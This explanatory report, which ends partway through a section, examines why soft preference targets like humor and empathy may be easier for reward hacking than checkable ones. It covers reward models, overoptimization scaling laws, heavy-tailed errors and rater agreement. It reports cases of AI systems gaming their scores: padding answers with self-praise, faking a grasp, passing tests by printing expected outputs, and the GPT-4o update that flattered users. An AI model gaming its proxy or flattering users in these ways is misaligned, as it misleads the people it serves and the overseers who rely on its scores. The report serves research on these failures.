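# Why Some Preference Targets Are Easier to Game Than Others

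## What a preference target is and what it means to game one

Companies train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give the answers people want, such as ones that are correct, clear, kind or funny. Each quality they want more of is a *preference target*. Training requires a number for every answer and cannot act on the quality itself, so developers substitute a measurable score, called the *proxy*. *Gaming*, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the target, whether or not the system intends it. The problem predates chatbots, and economists know it as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure."

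Some targets leave little room for opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others, such as humor, beauty and empathy, depend on how somebody responds, and many AI researchers expect training to game these more easily. Much everyday use is similarly open-ended, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended generation, such as fiction, advice and brainstorming.

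### From a target to a score

Take one model and two requests. The first asks for 348 + 476. The second asks for a joke about a dentist.

For the sum, the developer stores the answer, 824, and a few lines of code compare the model's final figure with it. This is a *rule-based checker*, and a target that has one is a *checkable target*. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a paper from Alibaba on training models to write, give the usual form:

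$$R(\hat{y}, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ is equivalent to } y \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the stored one. No one's opinion enters at the moment of scoring.

A request for a joke has no single right answer that developers can store and check against, so they usually start with human comparisons. A rater sees two jokes written for the same request and picks the funnier one. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on this kind of training, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. That question has no reference answer either. Developers collect comparisons because, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 8*, judging is far easier than generating. People can pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't yet write it themselves.

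Raters are slow and expensive, though, and training needs a score for every joke the model tries. So the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees request $x$ prefers joke $a$ to joke $b$. The reward model learns the score $r$, and the right side uses the logistic function to convert the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two jokes have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If $a$ scores one point higher than $b$, it is 73%, and if $a$ scores two points higher, it is 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

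The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a joke's score has no natural zero and no value that means "funny enough". The score only shows how the joke compares with other jokes, whereas a sum can be right on its own.

Developers have two common alternatives to a reward model of this kind. An *LLM judge* is a language model that they prompt or train to grade answers directly. It is cheap and quick, but it has its own biases. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare pieces of writing, with each pair shown in both orders, it gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time. A *rubric* splits the verdict into separate criteria, each marked as met or not met, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met. A rubric for the joke might award three points for a punchline, two for staying on the subject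 of dentists and one for insulting nobody, so a joke could earn all six points without making anyone laugh.

Jia and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, creative writing and long conversations at the other, and questions with loosely structured answers in between.

### How training uses the score

The simplest way to use a score is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This requires no training.

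*Reinforcement learning* changes the model. The model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, because what matters is the whole distribution of answers it may give. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

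$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the probability of answer $i$ up or down. Suppose the model tries the sum four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each. Once the model gets all four right, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the push stops. Some versions of the algorithm discard prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

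A reward model will hardly ever give four jokes identical scores. Because the formula divides by the spread, small differences count as much as large ones. If the jokes score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, the first gets an advantage of +1.41, whether or not it is actually funnier. Training on the joke therefore keeps changing the model long after training on the sum has stopped doing so. This follows from the arithmetic, but it depends on the version of the formula, and the variant that Motwani and colleagues use leaves out the division.

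To keep track of how far all this pushing has moved the policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, researchers use the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence, measured here in nats, is zero for a policy that hasn't changed from its starting point. If a policy used to tell a certain joke one time in a hundred and now tells it every time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for moving away from where it began.

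### Two places where a gap can open

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the distance between the true objective $r^\star$ and the proxy $\tilde{r}$ as a single difference, $\Delta = r^\star - \tilde{r}$. It helps to split that difference in two. Let $h$ stand for the score that the raters, or a written specification applied as its writers meant it, would give:

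$$\Delta = (r^\star - h) + (h - \tilde{r})$$

The first bracket is the gap between what people want and what the raters or the specification reward. For the joke, this gap opens whenever raters judge by something other than funniness. They may pick the joke that is quicker to read or less likely to offend. Lambert adds that the annotator's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison also influence choices, and that people's preferences drift while they are still labeling. The sum has this gap too, because its specification covers only the final figure, not the working. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding final answers alone encourages models to guess or to fabricate the reasoning.

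The second bracket is the gap between those judgments and the automated score. For the sum, the gap consists of bugs, such as a comparison that rejects "824.0". For the joke, it is everything the reward model failed to learn from its sample of choices, and it widens when the policy starts to write jokes unlike any in that sample. Developers also tune the reward model to predict choices accurately. That accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", is a different aim from producing a good policy.

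A symptom seldom shows which gap produced it. Jia and colleagues report that models trained on human preferences for creative writing often append lengthy explanations of how well the piece meets the request, even when the piece does not. These explanations may have misled raters, or raters may have merely tolerated them in good answers and the reward model mistakenly learned to reward them.

Much of the best-known experimental work measures only the second gap. Leo Gao, posting as leogao on an AI alignment forum, summarized a set of experiments in which one reward model supplied the true scores and another learned to imitate it. This design allows exact measurement, but it leaves people out. Gao wrote that the first gap, between labels and what people intend, plausibly contains most of the difficulty. If humor differs from arithmetic mainly in that gap, experiments of this type will understate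 the difference.

### Three senses of "easier to game"

To detect gaming, a researcher needs a *gold score*, a more trusted measure of the target that they use to check the proxy but not for training. It can come from careful human ratings or a much stronger model. "Easier to game" can then mean three different things.

One measure of how easy a target is to game is how little optimization it takes before the proxy and gold scores diverge. Typically, the gold score rises with the proxy at first, then peaks and declines while the proxy keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*. A target whose gold score peaks after 5 nats of KL divergence is easier to game, by this measure, than one whose gold score peaks after 50. The comparison only works within one training method, since Gao found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

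Another measure is how far the gold score then falls. It may drop slightly or end up below the untrained model's score. These drops are hard to compare across targets because a point of arithmetic accuracy and a point on a humor scale are different units. The share of the earlier gain that further training erases is a fairer measure, though few papers report it.

A proxy score can stop tracking quality without quality falling. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The rubric score climbed steadily to near its maximum. GPT-5.2 also judged the trained model's stories against the original model's, and the trained model's win rate leveled off at around 55 to 65% within a few hundred steps. The stories had stopped improving early, but they were still somewhat better than before training.

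The last is how hard the failure is to notice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics. OpenAI withdrew the update on April 28.

A target can be easy to game in one sense and hard in another, because the harm gaming does is separate from how easily people notice it. A program that passes its tests by printing the expected outputs fails completely at its task, but a programmer who reads it will see that within a minute. A slightly flattering tone does the user far less harm in any one conversation, but it can go unnoticed for months.

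### Verifier's law and the reply to it

This report tests the claim that aesthetic, affective and open-ended targets are systematically easier to game than checkable ones. Versions of this claim are common. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model, because such a signal is soft. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) draws the same contrast when it says that "a proof checker cannot be flattered".

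The strongest early form came in July 2025 from the AI researcher Jason Wei. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. From this he draws "verifier's law": how easily one can train AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable:

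1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check ranks solutions by how good they are, beyond right and wrong.

The sum meets the first four conditions on the list but misses the fifth, graded scores, which Wei fixes by averaging over many problems. The joke, when scored by a reward model, arguably meets the second, third and fifth, since the reward model is fast and can give graded scores to any number of jokes. It lacks agreement about what is good and a close fit between score and quality. So if jokes are easier to game, those two missing conditions must be the reason.

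Wei's law concerns how easily AI learns a task, and he does not discuss gaming. It bears on gaming because training can raise the score without improving quality when the check tracks quality poorly. But his fourth condition, that the check tracks quality closely, comes close to assuming this conclusion, since a task that meets it has a small gap between score and quality by definition. A fair test has to sort targets first by whether developers score them by rule or by opinion, and then measure how well the scores track quality. His evidence is also thin for a law. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he concedes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so hard-to-verify tasks are missing from the sample.

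Wei also grants that checking sometimes takes longer than doing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli that would take years to test. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* goes much further. It argues that people believe checking is easier because they are thinking about NP, the class of problems that computer scientists define by the ease of checking their solutions. Checking is easier within that class, but outside it checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. One commenter adds that multiplying two large primes is easy, while confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard.

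Other commenters answered that this proves little about practice. A customer who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with much less effort than it took to commit. The reply was that reviewers get by because nobody expects them to catch everything. A check has to hold for every possible input when an adversary is searching for whatever the checker will miss.

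A policy in training can play that part without hostile aims, because selection is enough. *Odds Law* (2026) shows why with a ratio. Let β be the chance that a judge accepts a good answer and α the chance that it accepts a bad one. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is good by β/α. Suppose half of all answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Nine in ten accepted answers are then good. If training favors whatever the judge accepts until most of the remaining bad answers are the kind it wrongly accepts, and α also reaches 90%, the ratio is 1 and acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is good. The judge itself has not changed. Developers usually measure its accuracy on ordinary answers, but its usefulness in training depends on its accuracy on the answers that training selects.

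Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiments fit this account. Before any training, they had Qwen3 models write several stories per prompt, compare them in pairs and select the best. GPT-5.2 judged the selected stories better than single attempts, even when the model chose between only two, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. This suggests that a model can judge fiction better than it writes it, though the only evidence here is another model's opinion. In the same paper's fixed-rubric run, the score climbed but the stories stopped improving, so the advantage of judging over writing under light selection did not make the score safe to train on.

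A target with a right answer can still be gamed if the judge cannot recognize that answer. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another's answers before accepting or rejecting them. Its verdicts were informative on graduate-level chemistry and physics, but fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The paper attributes this drop to the judge's lack of subject knowledge.

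For mathematics and code, the forum commenters suggested requiring a proof with each answer and rejecting any proof that is too hard to follow. A joke can't be checked this way because it doesn't come with a proof that it is funny. But a rater who laughs at a joke has found it funny, and she can't be wrong about that in the way she can be wrong about a sum. If developers want the laugh itself, the first gap may be narrower for humor than for a mathematical argument that the rater only half understands.

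## How strong optimization separates the score from the thing wanted

A weak proxy does little harm under light optimization. If a mediocre reward model picks the better of two dentist jokes, the winner will usually be somewhat funnier than the loser. If it picks the best of 60,000, the winner may be a text that scores well because of a flaw in the model. Somewhere between two and 60,000, extra selection stops helping. That point depends on both the target and the proxy. If soft targets are easier to game, they should reach it after less selection.

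### A model in place of the raters

The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models that are now very old. The study tracked the gold score as a policy moved away from its starting point. This required far more ratings than anyone would pay people to give, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) supplied the gold score instead, and its scores were treated as true by definition.

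The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same request, and the answer with the higher score always won. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies on a broad range of everyday instructions, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

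Averaged over many requests, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization increased. Individual requests followed this pattern less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. That answer's proxy score was almost four times as high as that of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

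*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The more answers a proxy scores, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a scoring error. The paper lists four ways the true score can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The abstract describes the rise and fall as inevitable, but the paper's own list includes three other possibilities.

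### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score $R$. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance.

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

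In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly that benefit wears off. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

where the gold score is α²/4β. At twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the whole gain has gone.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at

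$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

This formula can't hold at the very start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than a good fit, because the researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

To see what the coefficients do, take two invented targets that both have α = 1. The first has β = 0.10, so its gold score peaks at d = 5, or 25 nats. The second has β = 0.25 and peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. To turn nats into numbers of samples, rank the starting policy's answers by proxy score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an answer's place in the ranking. Best-of-n picks an answer at place $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, where the starting policy has density 1, so the divergence is

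$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence in nats | Gold score, β = 0.10 | Gold score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.60 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

The gold score for the first target peaks at about 200 billion samples. Nobody draws that many, so a developer who used best-of-n on it would see only improvement and might conclude that the target was safe. For the second target, drawing more than 147 samples lowers the gold score. At n = 16 both gold scores are still rising and are fairly close, so a developer who tested with so few samples could hardly tell the two targets apart.

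The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive, because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. These figures can't be compared directly with the best-of-n ones, because the two methods increase divergence at different rates. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

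The formula for best-of-n's divergence gives only an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence sometimes levels off well below that limit. For example, if a model can produce only twenty dentist jokes, best-of-n will soon return the top-scoring one every time, so further samples change nothing.

### What moves the coefficients

Larger proxy reward models were harder to game in Gao and colleagues' experiments. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so nearly all of the benefit came from the lower β.

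More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but training on four times as many new ones did. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

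In this setup, subtracting a KL penalty from the reward stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. If so, developers could test a reward model without training against it. But in later work on creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate of two kinds of LLM judge was usually worse to train on.

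Gao and colleagues read the coefficients as traces of two different kinds of error. One is plain noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. Then for each extra point of proxy score, the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of each point gained on the proxy reflects real quality. The gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise lowers α but can't produce a peak.

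The other kind of error appears when training produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep raising the score as answers get longer, even when they ramble. The researchers think β mostly measures this error. That is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately, but a later result supports it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that appears unlike the reward model's training data. With ordinary best-of-n, results still improved and then worsened as n grew, while with the penalty they kept improving.

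Fresh ratings should help with β for the same reason. If developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model at each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of β$d$ log $k$. The α term does not change. This assumes that the coefficients are the same at every stage, which the study did not test.

For soft targets, the effect of strong optimization depends on the kind of error in the ratings. If people's ratings of jokes are merely noisy, training on them will be slow and wasteful but will not make the jokes worse. For the jokes to improve and then decline, the error must grow as training changes the policy, as can happen when a reward model gives high scores to a surface feature that good jokes happened to share.

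### The same hump without a reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the policy itself so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This leaves no separate proxy to exploit, but it may not solve the problem.

Strong optimization can also make results worse in direct alignment methods such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. Models with a loose limit on this divergence often did best after only a quarter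 of one pass through the data. The smallest model fared worst. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The rise and later fall in win rates therefore looks well supported, but the exact formula for each method is less certain.

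Their explanation is that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose one rater prefers joke A to joke B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated joke C. DPO fits these two verdicts best by making A and B equally likely. A policy that tells each of them half the time does this, but so does one that always tells C. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions which conflicting verdicts can satisfy, infinitely many policies fit the data equally well while giving some probability to answers that nobody compared. Raters plausibly disagree more about jokes than about sums, though the experiments didn't include either.

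### How much optimization the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no law for it. A paper from September 2026 supplies one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much gold score a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons when the policy may move at most $K$ nats. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain Δ obeys

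$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request.

This formula combines two limits. The first is that even with perfect knowledge of quality, moving a policy by $K$ nats can raise its average quality by at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the early, straight part of Gao's curves. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ answers, of which about 2$pM$ are relevant to the request, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log $N$) above the mean. In this model the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, which is a severe simplification because a real reward model also learns something about answers outside its training data.

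In practice, $K$ should grow in line with log($pM$), so a tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats of movement. But under the simple form √log $M$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached under best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, √log $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score and log $M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that hardly distinguishes the two. For the larger proxies, √log $M$ fit better than log $M$. Both $M$ and √$M$ fit far worse in every setting.

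The law also held with noisy labels. The researchers drew each label at random according to the difference in gold score, which changed about a third of the labels, and the slow growth remained, although plain log $M$ then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. These results agree with Gao's interpretation that noise slows progress. But they cover only random disagreement around a single true score, and readers may disagree over a poem because they want different things.

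Soft targets could be worse off if they have a smaller $p$, which measures how well ratings on one request carry over to others. If knowing what makes a dentist joke work doesn't help much in judging a joke about tax returns, $p$ is small for humor, and the same number of ratings supports less optimization. This is only a conjecture, because Aouad and colleagues don't estimate $p$ for any target. Their requests included coding, mathematics and creative writing, but they fitted one curve to all of them, and only 8 of the 128 test requests were creative writing.

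### Why the shape of the error matters

So far the size of a proxy's errors has done most of the work. How often very large errors occur matters as well. An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Otherwise it has a *light tail*. People's heights have a light tail and their fortunes have a heavy one.

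*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. To see why, suppose training makes one in every thousand of a policy's answers score over 1,000 points too high.

Suppose optimization raises the share of answers whose proxy scores are over 1,000 points too high to one in a thousand. If errors exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the starting policy already gave such answers once in a billion. Making them a million times more common adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, because they are still rare. The average proxy score rises by more than a point, yet 999 answers in a thousand are as good or bad as before. If errors exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, a light tail, making such answers equally common requires about 1 nat. For errors of a million points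 in one answer per million, the divergence drops to 0.00003 nats with the heavy tail but stays near 1 with the light tail.

When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy score, almost no divergence and no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist and acknowledge that training may not find them. By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, they prove that the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty on divergence is relaxed.

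They then looked at two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. One test on random token strings was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

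Light tails and independence together rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the reward model's errors are not independent of quality, since the answers it overrates most may share features that make them bad. Kwa and colleagues also describe a case where a proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Strong selection then picks middling answers almost every time, because only an error can raise a score that high.

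A checkable target scored 1 or −1 can't have a heavy-tailed error, because no answer can score more than two points too high. The same is true of a rubric with a fixed maximum. Reward models have no maximum score by default. Developers can remove this difference by capping the reward, though a capped score can still be wrong about every answer the policy gives.

Other penalties may cope better with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of some order $a$ greater than 1:

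$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{a}\right]$$

Because of the power, making a very rare answer even slightly less rare adds a lot to the divergence. In the invented heavy-tailed case, the change that added 0.013 nats of KL divergence adds 6.9 nats at order 2.

Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary requests, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavier by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their sign. This doesn't change how answers rank, so best-of-n would pick the same ones, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it rose and leveled off.

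A second experiment trained a policy to feed token numbers directly into a reward model, which allows nonsense to score highly. The scores had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties, even though they weren't artificially stretched. Tails measured on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to the scores that strong optimization will find.

### What a model in the raters' place leaves out

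In all of these experiments a model supplied the gold score, so they don't measure the gap between the labels and what people want. leogao divides the gap they do measure into two parts: reward models don't capture their training data perfectly, and they are less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters' judgments were wrong, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would have taught the same trick. A similar problem appears in their riddle example. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored highest one about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment measured the choice as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, and any mistake that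 the gold model and proxy share will not show up as an error.

None of these studies fits separate coefficients for a soft target and a checkable one, so they don't show whether β is larger for humor than for arithmetic. Even a study that did could miss flaws in the ratings themselves. Suppose raters reliably prefer short jokes to funny ones, and a reward model learns their preferences perfectly. Stronger optimization would then make the jokes shorter but not funnier, and the score that stands in for the raters would never fall. Researchers could detect this only with a gold score that doesn't come from the same kind of rating.

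## Rater disagreement and the surface features that reward models learn

People disagree far more about jokes than about facts. This disagreement alone doesn't make humor easier to game, because a policy can gain only from what the score rewards consistently. So it matters whether raters who disagree about which joke is funnier still agree about something else, such as length.

### How far people agree

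Two people who choose between two jokes at random will agree half the time. Researchers therefore correct agreement for chance, often with Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the α in Gao's formulas:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The kappa (κ) family of statistics makes a similar correction for chance.

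*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the literature for figures on rater agreement about hundreds of qualities. Other figures come from single experiments. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) had a crowd mark tweets as humorous or not and rate how funny they were. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) had three unpaid volunteers rate AI-written stories from 1 to 5. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared AI-written stories in pairs. Motwani and colleagues also used pairwise comparisons, made by three professional annotators.

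| Question for the raters | Agreement | Raters and items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true? | κ = .68 | 5 annotators, 7,506 claims | Spangher and colleagues |
| Is this tweet humorous? | α = .57 | crowd, Spanish tweets | *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* |
| Which story is better overall? | κ = .55 | 3 professionals, 500 pairs | Motwani and colleagues |
| How offensive is this joke? | α = .52 | 20 raters per text | Spangher and colleagues |
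| How good is the story's craft? | α = .23 | 3 volunteers, 100 stories | Singh and colleagues |
| Which story has more empathy? | α = .19 | 7 students, 60 pairs | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |
| How funny is this tweet? | α = .16 | crowd, Spanish tweets | *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* |
| How funny is this text? | α = .12 | crowd, 10,000 texts | Spangher and colleagues |
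| How original is this story? | α = .04 | 3 volunteers, 100 stories | Singh and colleagues |
| Which story is better overall? | α = .04 | 7 students, 60 pairs | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |

People agree fairly well on whether something is a joke but poorly on how good it is. The Spanish tweets show this most directly, because the same crowd answered both questions. Even among the eleven people who each gave over a thousand labels, agreement was only .26 on how funny a tweet was, compared with .63 on whether it was humorous. *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026) had three of its authors label 200 YouTube videos. Their agreement was .61 on whether a video contained humor and .96 on whether it was stand-up comedy.

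People don't always agree on factual questions either. Spangher and colleagues list a comparison in which agreement among three fact-checkers was low (κ = .38), and a study in which 109 mathematicians split over whether a single proof was valid.

The table's order is only a rough guide because the figures differ in statistic, rating scale and rater training. Agreement also depends on how much the items differ. If all the stories in a set are about equally good, even careful readers will agree little. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* borrowed its criteria from an earlier study, which used stories by people and by AI models of very uneven quality. Averaged ratings in the earlier study had a reliability of .60. The later paper used pairs of stories from recent strong models, and its averages over five readers had a reliability of only about .27.

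The table reports agreement on which story is better overall twice, near the top and at the bottom. The professionals agreed with one another on 77% to 85% of pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8%. The students agreed on 51.9%, hardly better than guessing. The professionals were comparing a trained model with its untrained original, and they preferred the trained one 70.5% of the time, so the stories they compared probably differed more. They may also have been better judges. Either way, agreement about fiction is not always low, and a developer who compares clearly different stories may get fairly clean labels.

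### Noise, bias and taste

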